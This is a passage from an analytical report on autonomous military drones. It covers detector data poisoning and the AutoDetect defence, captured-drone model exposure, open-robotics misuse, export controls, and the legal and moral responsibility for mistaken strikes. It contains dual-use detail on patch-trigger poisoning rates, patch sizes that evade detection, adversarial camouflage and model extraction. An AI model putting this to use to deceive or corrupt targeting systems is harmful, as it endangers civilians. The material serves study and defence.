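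The same attack had worked better on civilian pictures. In the work that introduced it, poisoning 30% of the training data made YOLOv3 fail 48.5% of the time on MS COCO and 75.7% on VOC2007, another collection of everyday pictures. With the same share of data poisoned, YOLOv3's highest failure rate on MilCivVeh was 28.9%.

An opponent could hardly falsify 30% of a collection as large as MS COCO, but could more easily falsify a large share of the pictures of rare equipment. If developers can find only 50 pictures of a new howitzer, an opponent who supplied 20 of them would control 40% of the examples. The developers would be unlikely to accept false labels, though, if somebody who knows artillery looked at all 50.

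The researchers also inserted the squares digitally, in a corner of the picture. Nobody has yet shown that a model poisoned this way would react to a square painted on a real tank and seen at an angle and in bad light.

### Searching a collection for poisoned pictures

People can't check hundreds of thousands of pictures by eye as they can 50, so Liezenga and colleagues tried several existing programs that look for anomalies in images. Four came from factory inspection, where every picture shows nearly the same product and a scratch stands out. Three of these did no better than guessing on MS COCO, probably because photographs of streets and fields vary too much. A fifth program, PAD, which can locate and remove adversarial patches, did well on MilCivVeh but poorly on the larger collections. It was so slow that the researchers ran it on only part of those collections.

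Their own method, AutoDetect, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it. They trained it on ordinary MS COCO pictures, so it should rebuild an unnatural square badly. The software averages the rebuilding error within each 25-by-25-pixel window, takes the highest average, and compares it with the window errors in a small set of pictures known to be clean. If that average exceeds, say, 95% of the values expected from the clean set, the software flags the picture.

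The next table gives the chance that each program scores a random poisoned picture as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | MS COCO | MilCivVeh | VOC2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | 0.965 | 0.941 | 0.970 |
| PAD | 0.633 | 0.902 | 0.725 |
| PaDiM, the best of the factory methods | 0.637 | 0.538 | 0.555 |

AutoDetect needed only 99 clean pictures of vehicles for its comparison, few enough for a person to check in an hour. On VOC2007, where half the test pictures were poisoned, it sorted 95% correctly. Suppose it errs 5% of the time on both clean and poisoned pictures, and an opponent has poisoned 100 pictures in a collection of 10,000. It would flag 95 of the poisoned pictures and 495 clean ones. Most of the alarms would be false, but reviewers would have to check only 590 pictures instead of 10,000.

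The method works poorly on small squares. In MS COCO pictures, its score fell to 0.53 for squares 15 pixels wide and 0.50 for squares 10 pixels wide, because most of the window around such a square is ordinary background. A smaller window raised the score to 0.83 for the 15-pixel squares but helped much less with the 10-pixel ones. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that squares this small can poison a model well enough to matter. Yet in their own attack on YOLOv10, with 30% of the data poisoned, the 10-pixel square had the highest success rate, at 39%. That may be chance, since their results varied erratically with size, but it is a reason to keep looking for small squares.

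They did not test whether removing the flagged pictures and retraining would produce a sound detector. They expect AutoDetect to do poorly against attacks that don't use a patch, which would include the subtler clean-label attacks.

The shortage of realistic data limits all of these results. Most pictures in MilCivVeh are taken from ground level and show vehicles that appear large, whereas vehicles in drone footage appear small and are seen from above. The Ukrainian footage collections would be far better, but their owners restrict access, so independent researchers can't easily use them to study poisoning. Liezenga and colleagues ask for large military collections that include physical patches. Publishing one would help researchers but also give opponents pictures like those used to train military detectors.

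### What a captured drone gives away

An opponent who wants to deceive a detector needs a model to practise on. A widely used public model may be enough, because a pattern that fools it often also fools a version that an army has trained further, as the ARMOR experiments showed. Attackers can also copy a model without access to its weights by showing it many pictures, recording its answers and training a substitute to give the same ones. Researchers call this model stealing or extraction.

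A captured drone can give an enemy the actual model it runs. Some drones that Russia sent to Zaporizhzhia failed to explode and stayed largely intact. Ukrainian officials said that the Jetson Orin in one drone was not encrypted. This let experts view the stored terrain images and examine the code, which Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, calls readable.

The terrain images indicate which routes the drones follow, and local authorities can use the list of targets to decide what to cover or move. If the experts can also run the recognition software, they can check whether a screen hides propane tanks from it before anyone builds a hundred screens. Information from one dud also applies to every other drone with the same software, which may be a whole fleet.

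Encryption would make this harder, but it can't fully protect a drone that works alone. The drone has to decrypt its own model in flight, so it must carry the key, either stored on board or loaded into memory before launch. Designers can store the key in tamper-resistant hardware or have the memory erase itself after a crash. Weapons makers commonly use such measures, but they raise the cost of a drone that its users expect to lose.

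Autonomy makes a drone's capture more damaging. A drone that finds its own targets has to carry the map, the target profile and the detector into enemy territory, whereas a remotely piloted drone contains little more than a camera and a radio, because the pilot knows what to look for.

### The argument over open robotics

Civilian technology can endanger the army that uses it, but Righetti and Boulanin are more concerned about the danger to everyone else. They argue that openly publishing robot designs, software and research makes it easier for states and armed groups to build weapons, and that roboticists have given this little thought.

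They point out that few actors have the resources to make a nuclear or biological weapon, whereas "any motivated individual or group" can make a mobile weapon from open designs and shop-bought parts. Biology nevertheless has far more safeguards than robotics. bioRxiv and medRxiv, where biologists and medical researchers post papers before peer review, screen submissions for dangerous material. Robotics has no comparable screening, and most engineering students never take a class on misuse.

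The risk also depends on how finished the work is. The ideas in a theoretical paper on swarms need years of engineering before anyone can use them to cause harm, while tested and documented software may need almost none. Righetti and Boulanin expect the danger to grow as general-purpose robot models spread, because a model that can control many kinds of machine takes less work to misuse.

They don't want to close the field. Openness lets researchers check each other's results, speeds up the development of reliable systems and gives people in poorer institutions access to current knowledge. They write in a shorter version of the argument, published in IEEE Spectrum, that losing open resources would be "devastating" to robotics. They also accept that cheap drones and free software have helped Ukrainians to defend their country.

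Righetti and Boulanin's examples show that armies use open software, but it is harder to tell how much difference openness made. They name falling drone prices as the main cause of the spread in Ukraine. Without Betaflight, Ukrainian companies could have written or bought other flight software, though that would have taken time. A small armed group with no programmers would have found that much harder, so openness probably matters most for the weakest users. That fits their concern about militias and terrorists better than it fits their examples of the American and Chinese armed forces, which both reportedly use Meta's openly available Llama models.

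### What armed groups have actually used

The Islamic State is the best-documented case. Righetti and Boulanin report that for almost a decade such groups have misused commercial drones and open-source flight software in the Middle East, partly to get around no-fly zones. During the battle for the Iraqi city of Mosul in 2016 and 2017, Islamic State fighters dropped small bombs from quadcopters. A pilot watched the video, chose the target and released the bomb, so these were remotely piloted weapons.

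Other groups have sent drones along preprogrammed routes. In January 2018, 13 home-made drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria, and Russia's defence ministry said they had navigated by satellite to stored coordinates. Such a drone needs no pilot in flight, but it can't recognise anything, so it will miss aircraft that have moved from those coordinates.

There is no equally well-documented case of an armed group using a drone that identifies and selects its own targets. The parts are no longer the obstacle, since a suitable module costs a few hundred dollars and openly available detection models can already find people and vehicles. Armies spend much of their effort on getting software to tell tractors from howitzers and testing whether it does so reliably. A group willing to hit anyone in a crowd could skip that work, so the difficulties described in earlier sections offer less protection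 against terrorists than against mistakes by a careful army.

### Export controls and customer checks

The strictest American export controls on AI hardware cover the chips that train and run large models in data centres. They don't cover hardware that runs AI models locally, such as Nvidia's Jetson modules, according to Shilov (2026) in *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims*. A trader in a third country can therefore buy these modules freely and sell them on to Russia.

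The US government may narrow this gap. *U.S. Weighs New Export Controls on Nvidia's Jetson Robotics Chips* (EconoTimes, 30 November 2026) reported that officials were considering tighter rules for Jetson processors but had not decided which models, if any, to include. A separate new US rule restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips over the internet (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*). It matters for training large models but not for a drone that runs its software offline.

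Some chips get past even the strict controls. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Senators wrote in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips since June 2024. The Justice Department is reportedly investigating whether Megaspeed diverted some of them to China.

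Drone modules are much harder to track than data-centre chips. In May 2025, Russia was reported to be launching about 40 self-targeting drones a day. At that rate, it would need 1,200 modules a month. If each costs $400, the total is $480,000, a ten-thousandth of what Megaspeed spent. Customs officers would have to find those circuit boards among millions of similar parcels.

Sellers can check their customers. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* (2026) reports that Nvidia is expanding its restrictions on foreign sales and its tracking of chips. After the reports about the petrol station, Senator Elizabeth Warren had demanded that Huang explain to Congress how the company monitors where its products go, according to IANS's *US Senator calls for Congressional action over reports of Nvidia chips* (2026). A distributor that checks its buyers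 might refuse an order for 500 modules from a trading company founded last week, but it is unlikely to notice 20 orders of 25 each from ordinary-looking electronics shops. Network tracking is also easier for a server that stays online than for a module that never has to connect.

Investigators can also trace parts recovered from wreckage. If a serial number survives, the maker can find out which distributor received the module, then question that distributor or stop supplying it. Ukrainian intelligence publishes its findings partly for this purpose. When it released its analysis of the V2U, it also named two Russian and two Chinese companies as involved in supplying or assembling the parts, though such a list is only a lead until someone tests the evidence.

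Ukrainian intelligence argues that stricter enforcement would hurt Russia, which still can't fully replace foreign high-tech components. EconoTimes partly supports this, reporting that companies that gave up Jetson would have to revise, optimise and retest their software, and that Chinese alternatives may perform worse. This would probably delay Russian drone makers by some months and leave them with a somewhat worse detector. A worldwide control would force makers of farm and warehouse robots to do the same work. Controls on these modules therefore seem more likely to hinder Russian autonomy than to stop it, and their value depends on how much they burden civilians.

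Software is even harder to control. A detection model is a file, so people can copy it for free and send it abroad without passing customs, and nobody can recall it. Governments also can't use a model's intended purpose to decide whether to restrict it, because a network that counts vehicles in a car park can find trucks on a supply road. They are more likely to be able to control things that only a few organisations hold, such as labelled combat footage and the models trained on it. The American company that sells Ukrainian drone footage already limits access to approved users.

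### Licences, access checks and built-in limits

Researchers and companies can also set their own limits. Righetti and Boulanin ask them to treat openness as a scale from publishing everything to publishing nothing. A laboratory might release its work in stages and watch for misuse, give the full version only to people it has vetted, or publish a version with fewer functions.

Licence terms are the simplest measure. Boston Dynamics forbids its customers to arm its robots, and six robotics organisations, including Boston Dynamics and the Chinese company Unitree, called in an open letter for regulation of weapons on general-purpose robots. If a user breaches the terms, the owner has grounds to withhold updates, sue or blacklist the user. Those threats can deter a university or a company, but they do very little to deter an armed group, or an army at war that already has a copy. A government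 customer may also reject the terms outright, which is how the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began.

Access checks, or gating, would require people to prove their identity and state their purpose before they download high-risk code. Companies that make synthetic genes already do this, but they ship a physical product each time and can refuse each order, whereas software can spread after a single leak. Gating would work best for new and unusually capable packages. It can't restrict access to Betaflight, which has been public for years.

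Righetti and Boulanin suggest ranking robotics research by risk, with more screening for the higher categories, much as biologists rank laboratories by biosafety level. They rate drone flight-control software as riskier than an open design for a surgical robot, because people can misuse it more directly and on a larger scale. But a method that lets a delivery drone navigate without satellite signals also lets an attack drone navigate under jamming. Review before publication would therefore either hold back much of the field or stop only work that is openly about weapons, depending on how strict it was. Righetti and Boulanin also concede that laboratories, companies or governments could use such rules as an excuse to close off their research.

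Makers can build limits into their products, such as geofencing software that stops drones from entering forbidden areas like airports. Geofencing works well against careless owners, who are the majority, but it is weak against determined users because anyone who can edit open-source flight software can delete the restriction.

Righetti and Boulanin's remaining proposals are cheaper and less restrictive: teaching dual-use risks in core robotics courses, giving awards for good risk assessments, and keeping a record of real cases of misuse. The record would be particularly useful because the debate currently relies on a few famous examples. A systematic record could show whether armed groups mostly use open software, stolen software or the software that came with the drone, each of which would call for a different remedy.

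### Publishing an attack

The same dilemma arises for people who study how to deceive these machines, because their findings help both makers and attackers.

Whether to publish details of a weakness depends largely on how quickly the maker can fix it. If a detector fails on a new pattern, developers can retrain it within days, and publication mostly helps them. If a motion sensor in thousands of drones reacts to sound, the owners may have to replace the part or live with the weakness, so the case for withholding details is stronger. The Banshee team did this by not naming the drone it tested in flight. Righetti and Boulanin recommend leaving out the most dangerous details in such cases, as a well-known paper on AI and toxic molecules did.

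Secrecy also protects less when the opponent already knows the weaknesses. Armies that capture each other's drones find many of them, so silence mainly keeps civilian makers and allied developers uninformed. However, publishing even purely defensive work can help attackers. *AutoDetect* explains how developers can search their data for patches, but it also shows poisoners that small patches can go undetected.

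It isn't always obvious which side is the defender. A published way of deceiving the Molniya drone's detector would be protection for people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. When Ukrainian officials revealed that the drone's module was readable, they gave other cities useful evidence about what the drones are designed to detect, but also gave Russian engineers a reason to encrypt the next module.

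## Who is responsible when a weapon errs or is deceived

A screen that hides propane tanks from a drone may save the people at a petrol station, but the drone will keep searching and may attack something else. Suppose a commander sends a drone to search ten kilometres of road for half an hour and attack one military truck. Jamming cuts the radio link soon after launch. The drone finds a civilian bus, classifies it as a military truck with a score of 0.93 and hits it, killing passengers.

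This invented strike could have happened in two ways. The bus may have been unlike anything in the training images because a local company had built it on a truck chassis. Or it may have been an ordinary bus that the detector normally rejected, until enemy soldiers raised its score by sticking a printed pattern on its roof. The second case is more speculative because the vehicle experiments described earlier mostly hid vehicles from detectors and did not disguise buses as trucks.

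### Who knew what

| Person | Unfamiliar bus | Altered bus |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Knew that buses used the road, and could have asked which vehicles the developer had tested | Could have stopped the flights if other units had reported patterned vehicles |
| Operator | Saw nothing after the link failed, but could have questioned the search area before launch | The same, though with a working link the operator would have seen a bus with an odd roof |
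| Developer | Knew what the training images lacked, and could have warned the army | Could have tested known kinds of attack, but might not have foreseen this pattern |
| Opponent | Did nothing | Knew that the pattern would attract drones, and could have left the bus alone |

In the case of the unfamiliar bus, only the developer knew that the images contained no buses on truck chassis, and only the commander knew the road the drone would fly over. A one-page list of tested vehicles would have shown the commander that such buses were missing, so much of the blame may belong to whoever let the drone enter service without one.

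In the case of the altered bus, the opponent knew the most and could most easily have prevented the deaths. Whether that clears the commander of responsibility depends on what the law required before launch.

### How the law judges the launch

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, places its duties on the people who plan and carry out attacks. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes IHL, gives its view of how the law applies to autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The paper updates a position paper first published in October 2025 and does not bind states.

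Lawyers disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins. The ICRC argues that it begins when a person activates the weapon, because no human makes a judgement after that. On this view, the commander has to assess in advance every strike the drone might make, anywhere on the ten kilometres and at any point in the half-hour. The commander can't use the score of 0.93 to justify the launch, because it came later.

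The principle of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. The bus met neither condition. But the commander was trying to hit a truck, so this was not a deliberate attack on civilians. The more relevant rule is the ban on indiscriminate attacks, which include attacks not directed at a specific military objective.

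Two of the ICRC's examples fit this case closely. Activating the weapon is an indiscriminate attack if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger a strike, or doesn't know whether anything besides enemy military vehicles could trigger one. A commander who sent the drone over a bus route without knowing how its detector treated such buses would have launched an indiscriminate attack under the second example, even if the drone then hit a truck. The commander may have a better defence in the case of the altered bus, having had good test results for ordinary buses and perhaps no reports of patterns, although the ICRC expects users to understand how a weapon reacts to tampering and deception.

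The ICRC's test is hard to meet. On the shared road in the earlier example, a detector that wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the 4,900 civilian trucks would still flag about five. Read literally, the test would rule out machines selecting targets on almost any busy road, which is close to what the ICRC wants. The ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about how much of this follows from existing law.

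The law doesn't ban artillery, even though shells miss. A shell that misses usually lands near a point somebody chose, so the commander can check who is nearby. But a drone whose detector mistakes a civilian vehicle for a target flies to that vehicle, wherever it is in the search area.

Attackers must also take precautions. They have to do everything feasible to verify targets, choose weapons and methods that reduce harm to civilians, and cancel an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Once jamming had cut the link, nobody could cancel this attack. In the ICRC's view, the lost link does not excuse the attacker if another available weapon would have let a person intervene. If the unit had a fibre-optic drone with enough range, the commander may have been obliged to use it, and its pilot would probably have recognised either bus. Waiting until after the last bus of the day would also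 have helped in both cases, and would have been cheaper.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Hitting a bus brings no military advantage to weigh against the deaths, but the commander has to judge the risk before knowing the outcome. A 1% chance of hitting a bus may look acceptable for one launch that will probably hit an ammunition truck, but over 100 such launches the chance of hitting at least one bus is 63%. If an opponent starts putting patterns on buses to deceive the weapon, the commander can no longer rely on the 1% estimate.

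Some states weigh the advantage of an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that share an objective, such as destroying one air-defence system, but otherwise wants each strike judged separately. Judging strikes separately stops a commander from justifying a risky launch by the benefits of an entire campaign, but it also makes the campaign's cumulative risk easier to overlook.

Even with better recognition, a drone's detector could label an object correctly without establishing whether the drone may attack it. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a bus that carries military personnel for a time and then returns to civilian use. The bus could be a lawful target during the military journey but not afterwards, though it looks the same.

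### When unpredictability makes a weapon unlawful

A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. IHL bans such weapons altogether, while its ban on indiscriminate attacks applies to particular uses of a weapon. The ICRC considers a weapon indiscriminate by nature if its users cannot understand, predict or explain what it will do, because using it would be "tantamount to blind firing". It is especially concerned about weapons that change through machine learning after an attack has begun. It says complex swarms would likely be indiscriminate too if people can predict their behaviour only as probabilities.

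Gunners can predict where shells will land only as probabilities, so probability alone can't be the problem with autonomous weapons. But gunners' tables remain valid from one field to the next once they correct for wind and temperature, while a detector's error rate holds only for conditions like those in the test. A better criterion for responsibility is whether the user has an error rate that applies to the road where the weapon is used.

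By that criterion, a drone with fixed software and good results on similar traffic is not indiscriminate by nature, although sending it to a region with unfamiliar buses could still be an indiscriminate attack. If a drone changes its own target categories in flight, no error rate applies to it wherever it is used, because nobody has tested the version that attacks. The ICRC says states must repeat their legal review when learning changes how a weapon selects or engages targets, but no reviewer could do that during a mission.

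A weapon can also be predictable and unlawful. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (2026) quotes Kokhanovskyi, the developer who described Ukraine's reported "Terminator" test, as saying of the drones that "everything it sees will be killed". Even where there are no civilians, such a weapon would attack wounded or surrendering soldiers, whom the law protects. The ICRC points out that a soldier laying down a rifle and one about to shoulder it can look alike to a sensor, and that some states treat a white flag as surrender while others treat it as a request to talk. It concludes that only humans can reliably judge such gestures, but this depends partly on what software can do and could become less true as models improve.

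### What an opponent may do

International humanitarian law permits ruses of war, such as camouflage, decoys and false signals. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (International Review of the Red Cross, 2024), Kwik finds that countermeasures against AI are generally lawful on the same basis. Russia's striped military trucks are a straightforward example, because the paint is meant to make drones ignore them.

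Perfidy means winning an enemy's trust by feigning a status that the law protects. Painting a red cross on an ammunition truck abuses a protected emblem. A pattern that means nothing to people but makes software label the truck "ambulance" is harder to classify. Kwik prefers the view that the rule on perfidy concerns deceiving a human, because a machine only executes its program. The argument that this is perfidy is stronger if an operator sees the false label and cancels a strike, because the pattern has then deceived a person.

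On this view, the same pattern could be lawful against an independent drone and unlawful against a supervised one. But the danger to real ambulances is similar in both cases, because an army that keeps encountering false "ambulance" labels may set its drones to ignore the label.

Using civilians as human shields is unlawful. An opponent might instead make a drone detect dozens of imaginary civilians on the roof of a depot, so that it aborts its attack. Kwik's first instinct is that this is not shielding, because it endangers no real civilians, though he accepts that others could reasonably disagree.

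### When a deception is itself an attack

The soldiers who altered the bus fired nothing. A sticker is not violent, but lawyers increasingly define an attack by its violent effects, as they have done for cyber operations. If the sticker counts as an attack, the opponent takes on an attacker's duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution. Kwik's answer depends on what the opponent intended or could foresee:

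| What the opponent did | Is it an attack on Kwik's test? |
|---|---|
| Marked the bus so that drones would kill its passengers | Yes, an unlawful attack on civilians |
| Marked a bus among other objects so that drones would waste their warheads | Yes, if the harm was reasonably foreseeable |
| Made drones attack their own side's vehicles | Yes, with a duty to consider civilians nearby |
| Painted its own trucks so that drones ignored them | Usually not |
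| Corrupted training data for a drone that might fly months later | Less likely, because the harm is harder to foresee |

Deceptions that redirect fire towards civilians are older than AI. Kwik recalls that false intelligence from the British in the Second World War led Germany to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. The British presumably wanted to draw bombs away from military targets, not to destroy English homes.

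The Oslo Manual, a non-binding 2020 statement by legal experts, would hold an opponent who deceives a weapon responsible if they intended it to hit targets they chose, hit civilians or strike indiscriminately, but not if they merely foresaw that it would become indiscriminate. Kwik would hold the opponent responsible even then, because a careful user often can't spot an adversarial pattern before it works. His position seems better in the case of the bus, because otherwise an opponent could put patterns on every vehicle in a town and claim not to care which ones the drones hit.

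The commander can still be responsible. Kwik says users must keep their systems reliable, monitor them and intervene when civilians are in danger, although he limits these duties to deceptions that users can foresee and identify. One side's breach does not release the other from its duties, so both can be responsible for the same deaths.

Proving who was at fault would be difficult. Kwik notes that the weapon's user is probably the only party able to work out what went wrong. But a one-way drone usually destroys its own records when it explodes, and an army accused of killing bus passengers has a motive to claim that a sticker deceived its weapon.

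### The responsibility gap

A state can break these rules even when no individual has committed a crime, because a war crime also requires a guilty state of mind. Some philosophers argue that autonomous weapons could also leave nobody who deserves even moral blame. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an aircraft run by advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The aircraft identifies them correctly and has its own reasons for killing them.

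Sparrow starts from the premise that a just war requires somebody to answer for each death. He argues that the programmers can't fairly answer for choices they could neither predict nor control, and that the commander can't either if the machine really chose its own target. The machine can't be responsible because it would have to be able to suffer to be punished. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who have enough independence to escape their commanders' control but not enough understanding to be blamed.

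The bus drone attacks whatever scores above a threshold for one of its listed categories, so it is not such a machine. Sparrow granted that using a merely unpredictable weapon may be like firing long-range artillery, where the commander accepts the risk of a stray shell. His argument would apply better to a future weapon that could form its own goals. For current drones, it is mainly a warning against treating "the AI decided" as an explanation.

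Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, deny that there is a responsibility gap even for more independent machines. In response to the comparison with child soldiers, they argue that Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, is responsible for the killings those children committed. People who give weapons to agents that can't use them properly are responsible for the results. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, likewise argues that our existing moral understanding of war is enough to assign blame for any wrongful killing by an autonomous weapon.

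Simpson and Müller find a smaller gap in responsibility. An engineer designs a bridge to withstand specified loads and weather. If a flood expected once in 300 years destroys it, the deaths may be nobody's fault, because building for such a flood would have wasted money that could do more good elsewhere. Regulators might accept a drug that causes hallucinations in one patient in a thousand. The company that sells it is still responsible for the harm to that patient, but may not deserve blame. An army could similarly set a required level of reliability for a drone, and a rare strike on a bus might then be nobody's fault.

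The comparison works better for the unfamiliar bus than for the altered one, because an opponent looks for the detector's weakest point, unlike a flood hitting a bridge. Even without an opponent, an army that never ran the roughly 3,000 trials needed to confirm an error rate of one in a thousand can't say that the bus fell within an accepted risk of that size. Simpson and Müller also require that the weapon redistribute risk fairly, and the passengers had no say in the level of reliability.

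In *A Moral Bind?* (2023), Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard propose a "moral gambit", which would allow an autonomous weapon only if a person agrees before launch to answer for actions that nobody could predict or intend. The bus passengers' families would then know who was responsible, and a commander who had to sign might ask harder questions about the training images. But a signature doesn't in itself make the bus any safer, and a junior officer under orders may not be free to refuse. Taddeo and Blanchard reject the gambit for lethal weapons because the person taking it would be risking other people's lives.

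### Could machines obey the law better than soldiers?

People also kill civilians, sometimes on purpose. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin argued that robots could eventually behave better than soldiers. Robots don't need to fire first to protect themselves, and they don't feel anger or panic. They could also combine information from more sensors than a person can, avoid the human tendency to ignore evidence that contradicts expectations, and report crimes committed by the soldiers beside them.

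Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq. About 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating noncombatants, which included hitting people or damaging property unnecessarily. 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines thought noncombatants deserved dignity and respect. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to report mistreatment.

These figures show that soldiers are far from perfect, but they don't show that a drone would kill fewer civilians. Anger didn't cause the strike on the unfamiliar bus. A fair comparison would count the people human crews kill through rage, fear and mistaken identity, and the people machines kill through mistaken identity, on similar missions. No such comparison appears to exist. Arkin also wrote that distinguishing combatants from noncombatants and assigning responsibility were among the unsolved problems, and that it was too early to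 know whether the effort would succeed.

A robot has no need to protect itself, but this helps civilians only if its owner lets it hold fire, and the owner of a one-way drone has a reason not to. A drone's errors can also spread more widely than one pilot's bad judgement, because a pattern that deceives one drone can deceive every drone with the same software.

Arkin's argument would be much stronger if machines proved more accurate than humans in realistic trials, including trials against an opponent. Refusing to use them could then lead to more civilian deaths. Total harm would still depend on how often armies used them. If human crews made 1,000 strikes and mistakenly hit civilians in 0.4% of them, they would hit civilians four times. If drones halved that rate but were cheap enough for armies to make 3,000 strikes, they would hit civilians six times.

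### Objections that better accuracy does not answer

In *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, Robillard (2017) separates contingent worries about these weapons, such as their spread, from claims that they are wrong in principle. Strikes on unfamiliar or altered buses are a contingent worry, because better software could make them rarer. So are most of the ICRC's legal objections, except where the law depends on something a camera can't see, such as whether the bus is still in military use. Sparrow's responsibility gap is different, because it widens as the machine becomes more independent, even if the machine makes fewer mistakes.

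The argument from dignity doesn't depend on error rates. According to this objection, even if the drone works perfectly and hits an army truck, killing its driver, something is still wrong because no person considered the driver's life before the drone ended it. ICRC (2026) describes the problem as "effectively delegating life-and-death decisions to machines". Sparrow (2007) wrote that enemies are owed at least that someone accepts responsibility for the decision to kill them, and that to deny them this is to treat them like vermin.

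Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser give another version, which *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* summarises and rejects. They argue that moral reasoning can't be reduced to rules and that a machine can't act for the right reasons. On their view, a drone might attack only lawful targets and still lack what makes a soldier's restraint moral.

The main difficulty is that a person did decide to launch the drone. The ICRC insists in its own position paper that a human always makes the decision to attack, which seems to conflict with the claim that machines make life-and-death decisions. Both can be true if the human decides to attack a kind of object in an area and nobody decides about the particular driver. But that is also true of an anti-vehicle mine and of some artillery fire, so anyone who accepts those weapons has to explain what further problem the drone raises. Sparrow is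 consistent on this point, since he also condemns anti-personnel mines, partly because nobody takes responsibility for who dies.

The objection is strongest against weapons that target people, and the ICRC wants states to ban those. Such a ban would still allow a drone to kill a tank crew, because the drone's target would be the tank. The distinction makes sense as a way of reducing mistakes, since tanks can't surrender and are easier to recognise than combatants. It fits the argument from dignity less well, because the crew also die without anyone having considered them.

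Sparrow (2016) argues in *Robots and respect* that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics have usually admitted, but that something about it remains ethically troubling. That is a reasonable conclusion. The argument from dignity gives grounds for preferring human judgement where a person can exercise it. Whether those grounds outweigh a large, proven reduction in civilian deaths is a moral question that we cannot settle by testing.

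### A state fighting for survival

Some people argue that a country under invasion may accept risks that would be wrong in peacetime or in a war of choice. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible", and that international law will always clash with this to some extent. His prediction is plausible, but it does not show that such a country would be justified. The same outlet reports that Ukraine's defence ministry still requires a human to verify targets.

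IHL applies equally to the invader and the invaded, so a just cause does not make the bus a lawful target. Desperate circumstances can still affect how the rules apply. The law requires feasible precautions, meaning those that are practically possible given humanitarian and military considerations, and a defender with no fibre-optic drones left has fewer alternatives than a well-supplied invader. Destroying a truck that carries shells to the last road into a city also offers a greater military advantage than destroying the same truck in a quiet sector.

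The moral argument depends on who bears the extra risk. If the bus carries the defender's citizens through territory the defender is trying to free, they may gain from a successful defence, and their government answers to at least some of them or their families, though it still can't assume that they would accept the danger. If the bus is in the invader's country, its passengers face the risk without gaining the protection, and the government that launched the drone does not answer to them.

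## National policies and the negotiation of international rules

Civilians in an enemy country cannot vote in the country that launches a drone, so they depend on rules that country accepted beforehand. The most detailed rules for autonomous weapons are national policies, which each government can rewrite at any time. International talks in Geneva produced an agreed text in September 2026, but it is not a treaty, and states have given themselves until the end of 2028 to develop it.

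### How the Pentagon defines autonomy

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012, covers every stage from design to use. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition includes weapons that an operator can override.

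A semi-autonomous weapon is one that the military intends to use only against individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but all tanks of a given model do not. A drone is therefore semi-autonomous if it finishes an attack on a howitzer its pilot has marked, and autonomous if it searches a valley for any howitzer to attack.

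The GGE drew nearly the same line between specific groups and general classes. But the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category depends on how the military intends to use a weapon, not on what the weapon can do. The Pentagon can therefore treat a drone that is able to attack independently as semi-autonomous if its crew plans to keep that function switched off, even though the GGE's wording covers the drone. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) states that some American weapons are capable of full autonomy and are semi-autonomous only as a matter of policy. Commanders need specific approval before they use such a weapon independently.

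Weapons in both categories must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not define "appropriate". *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains that the 2012 version did not require a human "in the loop", which usually means a person who approves each attack. The 2023 version doesn't either. A commander who chose the area, time and type of target might meet this requirement without seeing what the weapon hit.

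### Who approves a weapon

Most new autonomous weapons need approval before formal development and again before they enter service. For the first approval, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review the design. They check, for example, that it accounts for risks to objects that are not targets. For the second, the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman check the test results, the training and the final legal review.

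A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. The rule is sensible because Project Maven's models performed much worse when they were moved from Afghanistan to the Philippines. But a developer who retrained a drone every two weeks would produce 26 versions a year, far more than officials of this rank could examine. How well the rule works therefore depends largely on who decides whether a change is substantial.

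One exemption from the senior review covers operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship by shooting at incoming objects such as missiles. A Patriot battery would probably qualify, although Patriots killed three allied airmen in 2003. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

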